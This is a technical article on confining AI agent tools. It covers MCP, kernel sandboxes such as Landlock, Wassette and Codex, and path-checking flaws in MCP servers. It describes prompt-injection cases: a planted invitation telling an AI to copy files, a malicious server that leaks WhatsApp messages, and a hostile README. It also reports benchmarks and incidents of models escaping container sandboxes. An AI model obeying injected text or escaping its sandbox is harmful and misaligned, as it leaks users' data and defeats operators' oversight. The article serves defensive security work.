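# Limiting what an agent's tool may read and return: content policy inside a sandbox

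## The example policy and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling other programs, known as tools. Tools read files, search databases or send messages, and they return text to the model. Operators commonly run a tool in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, network connections and other resources the tool can reach. Some operators also want a finer limit, based on the content of the data. For instance, they may let a tool read a mailbox but return only the dates of meetings. A rule of this kind is called a content policy.

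In this example, a company keeps its staff's working notes in /srv/notes. An agent uses a notes tool to help the staff plan their week. The company sets one rule for the tool: it may read files in /srv/notes but may return only summaries to the agent.

The read clause, which is the first half of the rule, protects everything on the machine other than the notes, such as the payroll, private keys and other people's home directories. The return clause protects the notes themselves. A note may record that a client's project is running late, which the agent needs to know, but it may also contain the client's phone number or a password. Whatever the tool returns becomes part of the text the model reads, and the agent can then send it anywhere it can send text, such as in an email or a web request. Both clauses are needed because a tool that followed only the return clause could summarise the payroll,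 while one that followed only the read clause could return every note in full.

### The agent and its tools

Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines the term this way: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The large language model (LLM) writes a request for a tool call, and the program around it, often called the harness, runs the call and adds the result to the text the model reads at the next step. So a summary from the notes tool ends up in the same text as the user's instructions and can influence every later call. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four popular open-source agents and found that all of them mix trusted and untrusted data in one such text.

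Most tools now connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's security guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes it as the de facto standard, and in July 2026 Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Under MCP, the notes tool belongs to a server. The agent's application requests a list of tools from the server and receives each tool's name, description and argument schema. To use a tool, the application sends its name and arguments, such as a file name, and receives text or structured data.

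The server can also publish a schema for its results, but this does little to enforce the example's return clause. A schema that requires a single string field, "summary", accepts the full text of a note as readily as a summary. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires servers to control access and sanitise their outputs, but it leaves the method to whoever writes the server. The overview of the Model Context Protocol specification tells implementors to treat tools as arbitrary code and states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", so something outside the protocol has to enforce both clauses.

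### What enforcing a rule involves

For the notes tool, a sandbox would be an environment in which the tool's process can open /srv/notes and no other directory; how operating systems build one is a matter for later. One way to think about what the process holds is the capability. The glossary of *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines it as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to use the object it names. An open, read-only handle to /srv/notes is a capability. The string "/srv/payroll" is not, since any program can produce that string, and something else must then decide whether to honour it. The MCP specification draws the same line in its advice on servers that keep state between calls: the identifier that such a server gives out "is a name, not a capability", so the server should check the caller's authorisation every time. (Confusingly, MCP also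 uses "capabilities" for the features that a server announces. That sense plays no part in what follows.)

A policy is a rule that separates permitted actions from forbidden ones. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker gives an example from his work on agents at Amazon Web Services: a refund tool that accepts only amounts below 500. A program can check that with one comparison, regardless of what the model has read or been prompted to do. The read clause seems similar, because a file is either in /srv/notes or not. It is much less clear what a program would compare to decide whether a paragraph is a summary.

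The component that makes the decision is the reference monitor, an idea that goes back to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor must meet three conditions: every controlled action passes through it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough to analyse and test thoroughly. The read clause needs a monitor where the tool opens files, and the return clause needs one where the result leaves the tool. An instruction to return only summaries meets none of these conditions, whether it is in the tool's description or the model's prompt. Real agents often have little more than such instructions. Pirch and colleagues report that the four agents they studied may express security policies as instructions in plain language, and that all four check file access at the same privilege level at which they process input, so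 an attacker who subverts the input processing already has the same privileges as the check.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a policy to hold. For the read clause, this is roughly the operating system's kernel and the sandbox's configuration. The return clause adds whatever judges or writes the summaries. Designers try to keep this list short. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent harness with mathematically proved limits on what a tool call can do, and its trusted base excludes the model, all tool results, all repository contents and all plugins. The harness also has a redactor, which removes strings shaped like passwords and keys from tool output. This is a small content policy, and the paper claims no guarantee for it.

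The last term is prompt injection, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes as data "meant only to be read" that a model obeys as an instruction. Suppose a staff member saves a meeting invitation from outside the company into /srv/notes, and the invitation contains an instruction for any AI that reads it to copy out the neighbouring files in full. A language model may follow that instruction, even though a person would ignore it.

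### Three cases the policy may have to withstand

How much enforcement the company needs depends on what it expects to go wrong with the tool.

The tool may have a bug. Anthropic's reference MCP server for Git, the version-control system, was supposed to show developers how to expose code repositories to agents safely. Techzine's *Multiple vulnerabilities found in Anthropic's Git MCP server* reports that the security firm Cyata found three flaws in it. One let calls bypass the path check and reach repositories outside the configured list, which is a failure of a read clause almost like the one in the notes example. Another let a caller create a repository anywhere on the file system. Cyata reported the flaws in June 2025, and the patches, released in December, removed the function for creating repositories. Other developers have made similar mistakes. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments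 fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October 2026 that several organisations had repaired the same flaw in their MCP servers, which let an outsider make the server send requests to addresses the outsider chose. The company can expect a buggy tool to follow the rule on ordinary requests, but not on requests an attacker has designed to trigger the bug, so it needs a check outside the tool for both clauses.

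An attacker may have written the tool. Pirch and colleagues cite the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, which in February 2026 documented hundreds of malicious "skills" for OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent. A skill is an add-on package of instructions that can include its own programs. The code of a malicious tool can't serve as a safeguard, and inspecting it once gives limited protection. The NSA guidance describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious MCP server to an agent that also had a trusted server for WhatsApp. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation and replaced it with a hostile one after its second use. The new description induced the agent to fetch the user's WhatsApp messages through the trusted server and disclose them. A sandbox around the malicious server would have made little difference, because the server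 needed only to have the agent read its text and never needed access to the messages' storage.

The tool may also be trustworthy and correct but read hostile text. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a Linux sandbox for agents' code, distinguishes failures caused by untrusted code from a growing class caused by untrusted data. The danger is greatest when one running context combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. *Sandlock* acknowledges that confining a single process cannot separate the three, because a legitimate step of the agent's work often needs them all.

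Whether the company can rely on the tool's code in this last case depends on how the tool makes its summaries. If ordinary code makes them, say by counting the notes and listing their dates, a hostile sentence in a note cannot change what the code does, and both clauses hold. If a language model inside the tool writes them, the read clause still holds as long as ordinary code chooses the files, but the return clause depends on a model that text in the notes can influence. The meeting invitation might then cause the model to copy out neighbouring files, even if the tool has no programming errors.

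Even an accurate summary can do harm. "The invitation asks the assistant to forward all notes to this address" is a fair summary of the invitation, but the agent might act on it. The return clause protects the secrecy of the notes but does not protect the agent from instructions in them. The *L3M* paper acknowledges that its own design has this limit. Confinement limits the damage a hijacked model can do, but the model can still be hijacked and can still misuse whatever authority it has.

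The cases can also combine. An attacker could trigger the flaws in the Git server through a malicious README file that the agent read, so prompt injection let outsiders exploit flaws that no honest user would have run into.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The worry behind the return clause dates back to at least 1973, when Lampson described it in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He considered a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on private data. The customer can already stop the service from reading anything beyond what he grants it, but two risks remain. The service may do its job badly, which the customer can detect from the wrong answers. It may also pass his data to its owner, which he will probably never discover. To prevent such leaks, the customer must run the service so that it can transmit information to no program except its caller, which Lampson called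 the confinement problem.

He collected ways a service might get data out and sorted them into three kinds. Storage channels use anything that the service can change and an outsider can later inspect. The simplest way is for the service to write to a file in its owner's directory. A subtler way uses file locks. If the system refuses to open a file for writing while another program is reading it, the service can signal one bit by keeping a file open or closing it, and the owner's program can read that bit by trying to open the file for writing. With two more files as clock signals, the two programs can pass a stream of bits, even though the service only has permission to read.

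Legitimate channels are outputs that the service has good reason to produce. Lampson's example is the bill, a copy of which must go to the service's owner. A dishonest service can encode data in the amount billed. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. Eliminating the leak takes much more drastic measures.

Covert channels, in Lampson's sense, are things that nobody intended for communication. For example, a service can alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine can detect the pattern from changes in its own speed. Other activity makes the signal noisy, but as long as the service has any effect on the other program's speed, suitable coding will get a message through, though perhaps very slowly. Later writers extended the term to storage channels like the file locks, and "covert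 channel" now commonly means any route for information through something not meant to carry it.

Lampson thought the problem could be solved in principle if the customer trusted the operating system to find and block every channel, but he doubted that anyone could rigorously list the channels of even a moderately complex system. For legitimate and covert channels he proposed masking, in which the caller, not the service, determines what goes into them. For instance, the customer can work out the correct bill from a published price list, so the service cannot vary the amount to hide data. If masking a covert channel takes too many resources, the customer can accept a limit on how much data it carries.

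The notes tool partly fits this scheme. If an attacker wrote the tool, the company is Lampson's customer and the attacker is the service's owner, who wants the notes to leak. But Lampson's customer is also the caller, and the service may tell its caller anything, whereas the company wants to restrict what the tool tells the agent that calls it. A notes tool that was perfectly confined in Lampson's sense, unable to leak through files, locks or timing, could still give the agent every note word for word. The returned summary is a legitimate channel, like the bill, but it can carry far more information. Masking does not work on it either, because the company would have to read the notes itself to fix the summary's contents in advance, which would make the tool unnecessary.

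The two clauses differ in difficulty and should be examined separately. The read clause concerns which files a process can open, and operating systems have mechanisms for controlling that, starting with process isolation.

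## Isolating the process: what a sandbox enforces already

By default, a program can do almost anything the person who started it can do. It can open that person's files, connect to any address and start other programs. Microsoft's *What is Wassette?*, which documents a sandbox for MCP tools, calls this the fundamental problem with current MCP servers, which run with the same privileges as their host process. A single flaw in the notes tool could then expose everything in the account.

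With capability isolation, the tool's process starts with no rights. The operator grants it access to named resources, and the kernel or another component outside the process blocks access to everything else.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the model calls a notes tool, which runs on Linux, to summarize this week's notes. The harness passes the call to a launcher, which creates a new process as a copy of itself, with all its rights. Before any of the tool's code runs, the new process gives the kernel a list of what the tool will need: read access to /srv/notes, read access to the tool's own program files and libraries, and the pipe that will carry the result back. The kernel attaches the list to the process, which can later shorten the list but not lengthen it. The process then loads the tool's program and starts it.

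A running program can't operate the disk or the network card itself, so it makes system calls, which are requests to the kernel for actions such as opening a file or connecting to an address. When the tool tries to open a file, the kernel checks the list of paths granted to it. The kernel returns a handle for a note in /srv/notes, but a call to open /srv/payroll fails with an error, and none of the payroll enters the tool's memory. When the work is done, the process ends and so do its grants.

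The kernel must have the list before the tool starts, because a tool that ran for even a moment without it could open the payroll and keep the handle. *Sandlock* therefore holds the new process back until every part of the sandbox is in place. The list must also cover any program that the tool starts, or the tool could start a command shell and have the shell read the payroll. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, likewise describes a sandbox as running a command with reduced permissions and keeping every process descended from it inside the same boundary.

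The kernel does well on two of Anderson's three conditions for a reference monitor. Every file access already passes through it, and an ordinary process can't alter it. It fails the third, which is to be small enough to analyse thoroughly, because the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code.

### The mechanisms

Linux has no single sandbox, so builders combine several kernel features. One is the namespace, which gives a process a private version of something that programs normally share, such as the directory tree or the network interfaces. To confine the notes tool, a launcher can create an almost empty directory tree and mount only the libraries and a read-only view of /srv/notes into it. No path in that tree leads to the payroll. A new network namespace likewise has no connection to the outside until somebody adds one. Docker containers use namespaces and add an image, a packaged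 set of files for the program to run on. Bubblewrap, a smaller launcher, sets up namespaces for a single command without an image.

Seccomp filters system calls. The process installs a short filter, and the kernel runs it on every later call. The filter receives the call's number and raw arguments, which is enough to forbid all network connections, for example. It can't enforce the read clause, though, because a program passes a file name as the address in memory where the name begins, and the filter can't read the memory at that address. It therefore can't distinguish a request for /srv/notes from a request for /srv/payroll.

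Landlock, a newer part of the kernel, fills that gap. Any process, even one without administrator rights, can give it a list of directories and the operations to allow in each. Later versions added rules for network ports and for some of the ways processes on one machine communicate. *Sandlock* needs Linux 6.12 or later for these rules and does not start on older versions, because it would have to run with weaker rules than the operator wrote.

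On macOS, a mechanism called Seatbelt provides most of this isolation. A launcher writes a profile, a text file of rules about files, network access and other operations, and uses the program sandbox-exec to run the command under it. While looking for the sandbox in OpenAI's coding agent, Willison (2025) found sandbox-exec "grossly under-documented", which makes it harder to know exactly what a profile forbids.

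WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that run inside another program, called the runtime. Code in this format can't make system calls. It can only compute within its own memory and call functions the runtime passes in. The runtime can therefore prevent the code from opening files by passing in no function for it, or let the code use one directory by passing in a handle to that directory. This is closer than the other mechanisms to a capability as an unforgeable ticket. The runtime does the checking instead of the kernel, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base.

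A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, with its own kernel, and is controlled by a program called a hypervisor. Namespaces, seccomp, Landlock and Seatbelt all run the tool on the same kernel as the rest of the machine, so a bug in that kernel can undo them. A program that takes over the kernel inside a virtual machine can still reach only what the virtual machine can, such as folders the operator mounted into it.

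*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes, one of which emulates an entire PC in WebAssembly. The agent runs on the user's computer but sends its commands to a Linux system inside the sandbox. The commands can reach the folders that the user mounts and, through a proxy, the hosts that the user allows. The proxy can also add secret keys to outgoing requests, so the agent never holds them. Willison writes that a sandbox "doesn't depend on any model's judgment", unlike the AI reviewers that some coding agents use to decide whether a command is safe.

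Sandboxes with stronger separation usually take longer to start. *Sandlock* reports startup times of about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker (a lightweight virtual machine), 300 for Docker without administrator rights, 30 for launchers such as bubblewrap, and 6 for its own sandbox. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so the user can notice the difference.

### Codex: confining commands where they already run

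Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands on developers' own computers. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that these commands don't run in a container or virtual machine because a developer's laptop often has a one-off collection of tools and settings that takes work to reproduce elsewhere. Codex instead uses the sandboxing tools available on each operating system. The *Sandbox* page in OpenAI's product documentation lists Seatbelt for macOS and bubblewrap for Linux. An earlier Linux version used Landlock for files and seccomp for the network, according to *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025).

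By default, a command may write only in the workspace, the project directory where the user is working. It cannot write to two subdirectories there, one holding Codex's settings and the other Git's data, which includes scripts that Git runs automatically. The command has no network access, but it can read files almost anywhere, which matters for the read clause. When a command needs more access, Codex asks the user.

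Users can also write their own lists. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles that mark each path "read", "write" or "deny" and each web domain "allow" or "deny". For paths, a more specific entry overrides a broader one, and "deny" takes precedence between equally specific entries. A profile can therefore make a project writable but block reads of any file whose name ends in ".env", where developers often store passwords.

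Windows had no ready-made equivalent, and Wiesen describes building one. His first prototype restricted file writes through Windows's own access checks. It could not use the Windows firewall, which needs administrator rights to configure, so it tried to discourage network use through the command's environment. It set variables that directed web traffic to a dead address, and it placed dummy versions of remote-login programs where the command would find them before the real ones. This stopped many ordinary tools, but a program could ignore the variables and open a connection directly, so Wiesen calls the restriction "advisory". The current version enforces the restriction by running commands under a separate Windows user account and using firewall rules to block all outbound traffic from that account. An administrator must approve the setup.

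Wiesen's team also considered Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, and judged its isolation much stronger. They rejected it because Codex has to work on the user's actual files and tools, and because the home editions of Windows don't include it.

### Wassette: a permission list for each tool

Microsoft's Wassette is a closer match for the notes example than Codex, because it confines MCP tools rather than the commands a model runs. It is an MCP server that loads tools as WebAssembly components and runs each with its own permissions. A new tool starts with no permissions. The user can grant it access to file paths, network hosts and environment variables, allot it memory, and later revoke these grants one by one or all together.

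Microsoft demonstrates this with a tool that fetches web pages. A user of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, loads the tool and requests a summary of a post on one of Microsoft's blogs. The tool can't reach the site, so Copilot asks the user to give the tool access to that one domain. The tool then fetches the post and returns it in full, and Copilot's model writes the summary. The permission limits which domain the tool can reach but not how much of the post it may return.

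Wassette also gives the operator fewer things to trust. Normally the operator has to trust every server's code, but Wassette puts one runtime between all the tools and the machine. The drawback is that developers have to rewrite their existing servers as WebAssembly components. Microsoft acknowledges this and is exploring AI tools to help.

### Sandlock: fixed rules and a supervisor

*Sandlock* divides its rules by whether they can be settled before the tool starts. The operator can decide in advance that the tool may read /srv/notes, for example, and the tool cannot change that later. Sandlock turns these rules into Landlock lists and seccomp filters, which the kernel enforces on its own. Other rules depend on a value that exists only while the tool runs, such as a connection's destination address or the page a web request is for. For these, the kernel pauses the system call and notifies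 a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox, which allows the call, refuses it or carries it out on the tool's behalf.

The supervisor has to guard against a race. If it approved a destination in the tool's memory and let the kernel continue, the kernel would read the destination again. By then, another thread of the tool could have replaced it with a forbidden one. So the supervisor copies the destination once, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. File paths avoid the problem because Landlock handles them inside the kernel. If neither the kernel's rules nor the supervisor can check an operation without a race, Sandlock refuses it.

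The supervisor can also inspect the command line of any program the tool starts and tighten the rules partway through a run. The paper warns that checking a program's name does not contain hostile code, which can rename a forbidden program or reimplement it.

The fixed rules add very little overhead. On the developers' workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command, while Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock from start to finish. The database Redis handled 75,200 write requests a second inside the sandbox and 75,500 outside it, a difference within measurement noise. Supervised operations slow down more. When the supervisor had to check each message, a short message and its reply took 55 microseconds, compared with 20 without the sandbox. Even that is tiny compared with a call to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second.

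These overheads are small enough for an MCP server to create a new sandbox for every call. A long-running server can start each tool call as a separate process with that tool's own list, so the notes tool and an email tool on the same server don't have to share any rights.

### A list that can be written down and tested

All these systems aim to ensure that a process makes only the outside accesses its operator has listed, whatever code it runs and whatever input it receives. Each entry in the list pairs a resource with an operation, such as "/srv/notes, read". Because the decision to allow an access depends only on the resource and the operation, this property holds even for a program that nobody has inspected. It assumes that the kernel or runtime works correctly and that the operator wrote the list correctly.

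In Wassette's format, the read clause of the notes policy comes to a few lines:

```yaml
version: "1.0"
description: "Notes tool"
permissions:
  storage:
    allow:
    - uri: "fs:///srv/notes/**"
      access: ["read"]
```

The file grants no network hosts, so the tool has no network access. A colleague can review it in a minute.

A sandbox's rules are also easy to test, because each entry calls for one access that should succeed and a similar one that should fail. *Sandlock* reports ten checks of this type, and all came out as the rules required. Reads and writes worked inside the granted directories and failed outside them, connections worked only to listed hosts, and a process without a grant could not read a directory that a neighbouring process could. The limits on memory and on the number of processes also held. This is good evidence that the rules were in force, but none of the checks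 involved an attack on the kernel, which the paper assumes to be sound.

### What the tool may do with the bytes

Wassette's permissions file cannot limit what a tool returns, because its permissions cover only storage, network hosts, environment variables and memory.

Suppose the notes tool opens a 4,000-byte note that contains a client's phone number. The file is in /srv/notes, so the kernel allows the read. The tool then writes a result to the pipe, which is also on the tool's allowlist. The kernel allows this write whether it contains a two-line summary or all 4,000 bytes. A hijacked model inside the tool could likewise copy out the neighbouring notes using only permitted reads and writes.

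Cutting off the tool's network doesn't prevent this either, since the result still goes to the agent. The Codex sandbox, for example, blocks direct uploads by default, but the model runs in the cloud, so any command output the model reads leaves the machine.

An example in the *Sandlock* paper shows the same limit. Two sandboxes are connected by a pipe. The first can read a directory of private data and prints a file from it. The second cannot access that directory and converts the text it receives to capital letters. If the second program were hijacked, it could not open any other private file, but the pipeline still outputs the entire first file in capitals. The paper states that the system limits what each stage can reach but not the content of the pipe.

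Sandlock enforces its rules for web requests through a proxy that reads each request and checks its method, host and path. These describe only where the request is going and what kind of operation it is. Sandlock's developers are exploring a separate gateway that would examine the same traffic and apply rules about meaning.

Permitted writes can cause trouble too. OpenAI gives the example of a command that stays within the Codex sandbox but alters a locally installed copy of Prettier, a code formatter. Git often ignores the directory that holds such packages, so the change may not appear in the project's history. If the developer's editor runs Prettier whenever a file is saved, the altered code then runs outside the sandbox. OpenAI relies on the model's training to make such behaviour less likely. The notes tool can't do this because it has no write access.

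### When isolation itself fails

A list of permitted resources is only as reliable as the boundary that enforces it. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), by Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, measures how well language models break out of containers. Its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, has 18 scenarios in which a model can run commands inside a container and has to read a file outside it. A virtual machine surrounds the container, so a successful escape does no harm.

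Each scenario contains a known weakness that the researchers planted. Eight are in the container software or its settings, six are in the kernel and its controls, and four are in Kubernetes, a system that manages large groups of containers. The model is told that it has to escape but not which weakness is present.

In the original runs, which gave each model five attempts at each scenario, GPT-5 escaped in 50% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. The large models did best on simple configuration mistakes, such as a container with far too many privileges. Both models succeeded in 40% of attempts on medium-difficulty scenarios, and no model solved any of the hardest ones. Many attempts cost only about a dollar. Within two months the researchers had to update the paper. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every scenario at least once in five attempts, with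 a budget 40 times as large. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the model's attack had crashed it.

These figures don't measure how likely a model is to escape a well-maintained system, because the researchers planted the weaknesses, let the models act freely inside the container and had nobody watching for attacks. Careful configuration removes many of these weaknesses, and installing updates promptly removes most of the rest. But during development the models also found four ways out that the researchers, who were experts in sandboxing, had left open by mistake. One used default login details that still worked on the surrounding virtual machine.

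Marchand and colleagues advise developers not to rely on plain Docker isolation. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges. *Sandlock*, which shares the host's kernel, likewise recommends a lightweight virtual machine for hostile code from many users. For the company with the notes tool, the choice depends on who wrote the tool. If its own staff wrote it and the agent can only request a summary, an attacker would have to gain control of the process before trying to escape, so Landlock or a namespace is probably enough. If a stranger wrote it, the attacker's code is already running inside, and a virtual machine is the safer choice.

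A process can escape through a service that its sandbox permits, even if the container and the kernel have no fault. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models under evaluation got out of their sandboxes and onto the internet through a permitted package service. An operator who puts a service on the list therefore has to consider everything the service can do for its caller, which is much harder to write down than a path. The notes tool needs no such service. Its list contains only its own program files, the pipe for its result, and the directory /srv/notes.

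## Restricting reads to one directory

The kernel restricts the notes tool to /srv/notes only if somebody has configured it to. Many MCP servers instead run with all of their user's rights and enforce a directory limit in their own code. Such a server receives a file name from the agent, checks whether the name lies inside the permitted directory, and opens the file if it does. The server checks only a string, although the limit is meant to apply to the file itself. Servers have often got this check wrong, including the ones Anthropic published as examples for other developers.

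### How a path leads to a file

On Linux and macOS, the file system keeps a record for each file, called an inode, which holds the file's owner, size and permissions and the location of its contents on disk. The file's name is stored separately in a directory, which is a list that pairs names with inodes. To open /srv/notes/monday.md, the kernel starts at the top of the directory tree and looks up "srv", then "notes" inside that directory, then "monday.md" inside that one. The program gets whichever file the last lookup finds. Zed's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for a code editor with a built-in agent, describes a path as a location where an inode might exist. The inode at a path can change from one moment to the next.

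A file can be defined as inside /srv/notes if the kernel can reach it from that directory by going only downwards. A requested path that begins with "/srv/notes" may still lead somewhere else.

Checking only that a path starts with the permitted directory, /srv/notes, can allow reads outside it. If the company also keeps /srv/notes-private, that path passes the check because it begins with the same ten characters. The path /srv/notes/../payroll also passes, but it leads to /srv/payroll because ".." refers to the parent directory.

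A symbolic link is a small file that contains another path. When the kernel reaches one during a lookup, it continues from that other path. An administrator might move old notes to a larger disk and leave a link to them called "archive" in /srv/notes. The string /srv/notes/archive/2024.md doesn't show that the file is on the other disk.

A hard link is a second directory entry for the same inode. Neither entry is the original or points to the other. If the payroll file has a second entry in /srv/notes, it is inside /srv/notes by the definition above, even though nobody meant to share it.

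If a server checks a path and then opens it, the kernel looks the path up twice, and the file behind the path can also change between the two lookups. Anyone who can write to the directory could replace an ordinary note with a symbolic link in that time, even if they have no rights over the file it points to. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The notes tool can't write to /srv/notes, but the staff can, and so can any other tool the agent uses to save notes.

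A server also can't assume that the string comes from a well-meaning user. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) got models to repeat text formatted as a tool call, and the software around the model then ran the call with exactly the arguments in the text. They reproduced this in six agent frameworks and concluded that a tool should treat every argument as potentially hostile.

### Remedies, from weakest to strongest

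A server can check a requested path by comparing strings. It deletes each ".." together with the name before it, then compares the result with /srv/notes one name at a time, so that "notes-private" doesn't pass for "notes". This handles neighbouring directories and simple uses of "..", but it can't detect links, because they are recorded on the disk and not in the string.

Links can also make a server resolve ".." incorrectly. Suppose /srv/notes/archive is a symbolic link to /srv/old/archive. The kernel resolves /srv/notes/archive/../plan.md to /srv/old/plan.md, but a program that only edits the text of the path gets /srv/notes/plan.md. If the server checks the edited path but opens the original, it checks one file and opens another. The file system on a Mac normally ignores case in file names, so a rule that forbids "secrets.env" by comparing strings may let "SECRETS.ENV" through.

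Most programming languages have a function, often called realpath, that follows every link in a path and returns the path of the actual file. The server resolves both the permitted directory and the requested path this way, then checks that the second is inside the first. This catches requests that use symbolic links or ".." to leave the directory. It doesn't catch hard links, because a hard link is just another name for the same file, and the path could still be changed between the check and the opening of the file.

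If a server also writes files, realpath can't resolve the path of a file that doesn't exist yet, so the server has to resolve the deepest existing directory in the path and work from there. OpenClaw does this when an operator asks it to make a folder visible inside its sandbox, according to its *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*. It checks the path as written, then again after resolving the part that exists.

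**Opening files relative to a directory handle.** The server can avoid the race by having the kernel check the path and open the file in one operation. Linux has offered this since 2020 through a system call named openat2. The server opens /srv/notes once, when it starts, and keeps the handle. For each request, it gives the kernel that handle and the rest of the path:

```c
struct open_how how = {
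    .flags   = O_RDONLY,
    .resolve = RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_NO_XDEV,
};
int fd = syscall(SYS_openat2, notes_dir, "2026/week-49.md",
                 &how, sizeof(how));
```

RESOLVE_BENEATH makes the kernel reject any lookup that would leave the directory, whether through "..", an absolute path or a symbolic link. A relative link from one note to another still works. RESOLVE_NO_XDEV stops the lookup from crossing into anything mounted inside the directory. If someone moves directories during the lookup and the kernel can't confirm that a ".." stayed inside, the call fails and the server can try again. When the call succeeds, the server receives a handle to the same file that the kernel checked.

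Zed uses handles for a similar reason. When a user approves a path, Zed opens it and keeps the handle, so a later change to the path can't redirect the permission. This protection is less certain for Windows files that a command reaches through WSL, the Linux environment inside Windows. There the handle is tied to a Linux inode that stands in for the Windows file, and Zed's developers found no guarantee that the inode will always refer to the same Windows file. They couldn't exploit this in their tests, but Zed shows a warning in these cases.

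Like the weaker remedies, openat2 does not catch hard links. It also restricts only the code that calls it. If the notes tool uses a library that opens files in the ordinary way, or starts another program, that code has the user's full rights. An attacker who wrote the tool would not use openat2.

In WebAssembly, the tool can open a file only by giving the runtime a relative path and the directory handle it received at the start, which WebAssembly developers call a preopened directory. The tool can't reach anything outside that directory as long as the runtime does the confined lookup correctly.

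A launcher can restrict reads by mounting only /srv/notes and the tool's own program files. The restriction then covers the whole process and every program it starts, whichever system call they use. A symbolic link to /srv/payroll fails because the kernel follows it within the tool's private file tree, where that path doesn't exist. Landlock has much the same effect but keeps the ordinary file tree, so the kernel follows the link but blocks the tool from opening the payroll files.

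A hard link that is already in /srv/notes will still open. The tool can't create a hard link to the payroll file because it has no way to refer to that file, so the company needs to worry only about links that other people make. It can prevent those by keeping the notes on a separate file system, because a hard link can't point to a file on another file system.

The operator can also mount too much. OpenClaw's documentation warns that anything mounted is visible in the container, and writable unless the operator marks it read-only.

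### The record of the reference servers

The reference Filesystem MCP server takes a list of permitted directories when it starts and checks every request against that list. In March 2025 the security firm Cymulate reported two flaws in those checks, and Anthropic released fixes on 1 July. Both flaws are listed in CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws, and are rated 7.3 out of 10 for severity.

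In CVE-2025-53110, the server checked only whether the requested path began with the permitted one, so a neighbouring directory whose name started the same way would pass. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, confirms that this could give access to unintended files.

OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) describes access to unintended files through symbolic links inside the permitted directories. Cymulate traced this to the server's error handling, which could lead it to check the directory containing a link instead of the link's target. Cymulate also showed that, because the server could write files, an attacker could go on to run code on the machine.

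In Cymulate's tests, Claude recognised that it had read a directory outside the ones it was allowed to access and commented that this might be a security vulnerability, but the server had already carried out the request.

Other developers have made the same kind of mistake. GitLab's *CVE-2025-67364* (2026) covers fast-filesystem-mcp, a separate server that checked paths with `path.resolve`, which only tidies up the path string and doesn't follow symbolic links.

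The reference Git server's --repository setting should restrict it to one code repository. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), the server never compared the path in a tool call with this setting. Cyata found this flaw, and the fix resolves both paths, following symbolic links, before comparing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server* reports that all three flaws Cyata found in the server affected default installations and that an attacker could use them to load arbitrary files into the model's context.

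*CVE-2026-27735 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes one of the later boundary flaws, which was in the function that adds files to a repository. The server called a programming library for this instead of Git's own command, and the library accepted paths that used ".." to lead out of the repository. Version 2026.1.14 fixed the flaw.

Another fix came on 28 October 2026. *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out* (rulestack, 2026) describes how a subdirectory could contain a file named .git that pointed to a repository elsewhere, which tool calls could then read and change. Git uses such files legitimately, for instance when one project contains another. The operating system treats a .git file as ordinary text, not a link, so resolving symbolic links doesn't reveal where it points. The server has to interpret the file as Git does to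 detect the problem.

An advisory for the Filesystem server came out the same day, for what rulestack calls a regression, a problem that had returned after an earlier fix. Git's own developers have far more experience with these checks and still make mistakes. Help Net Security's *Git fixes six vulnerabilities, including code execution during recursive clones* (2026) reports a flaw from November 2026 in which an extremely long path could pass Git's safety checks under one name, but Git then wrote the file under a shorter one.

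A mount would have limited the damage from all of the MCP server flaws, because each let a caller reach only what the server's process could reach. Geordie AI's *How to Actually Patch CVE-2025-68145, CVE-2025-68144, and CVE-2025-68143 in mcp-server-git* makes this point about running the Git server in a container. It also reports that the official container image was out of date and still contained the vulnerable code. With that image, the mount protected the machine's other directories, but everything mounted in the container remained exposed to the old bugs.

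### How common path bugs are

Ananto and colleagues looked for such bugs on a larger scale. They started with a catalogue of 13,875 MCP server records and kept only open-source Python or JavaScript projects with at least ten GitHub stars, a rough sign of use. They could build and properly test 273 of these servers.

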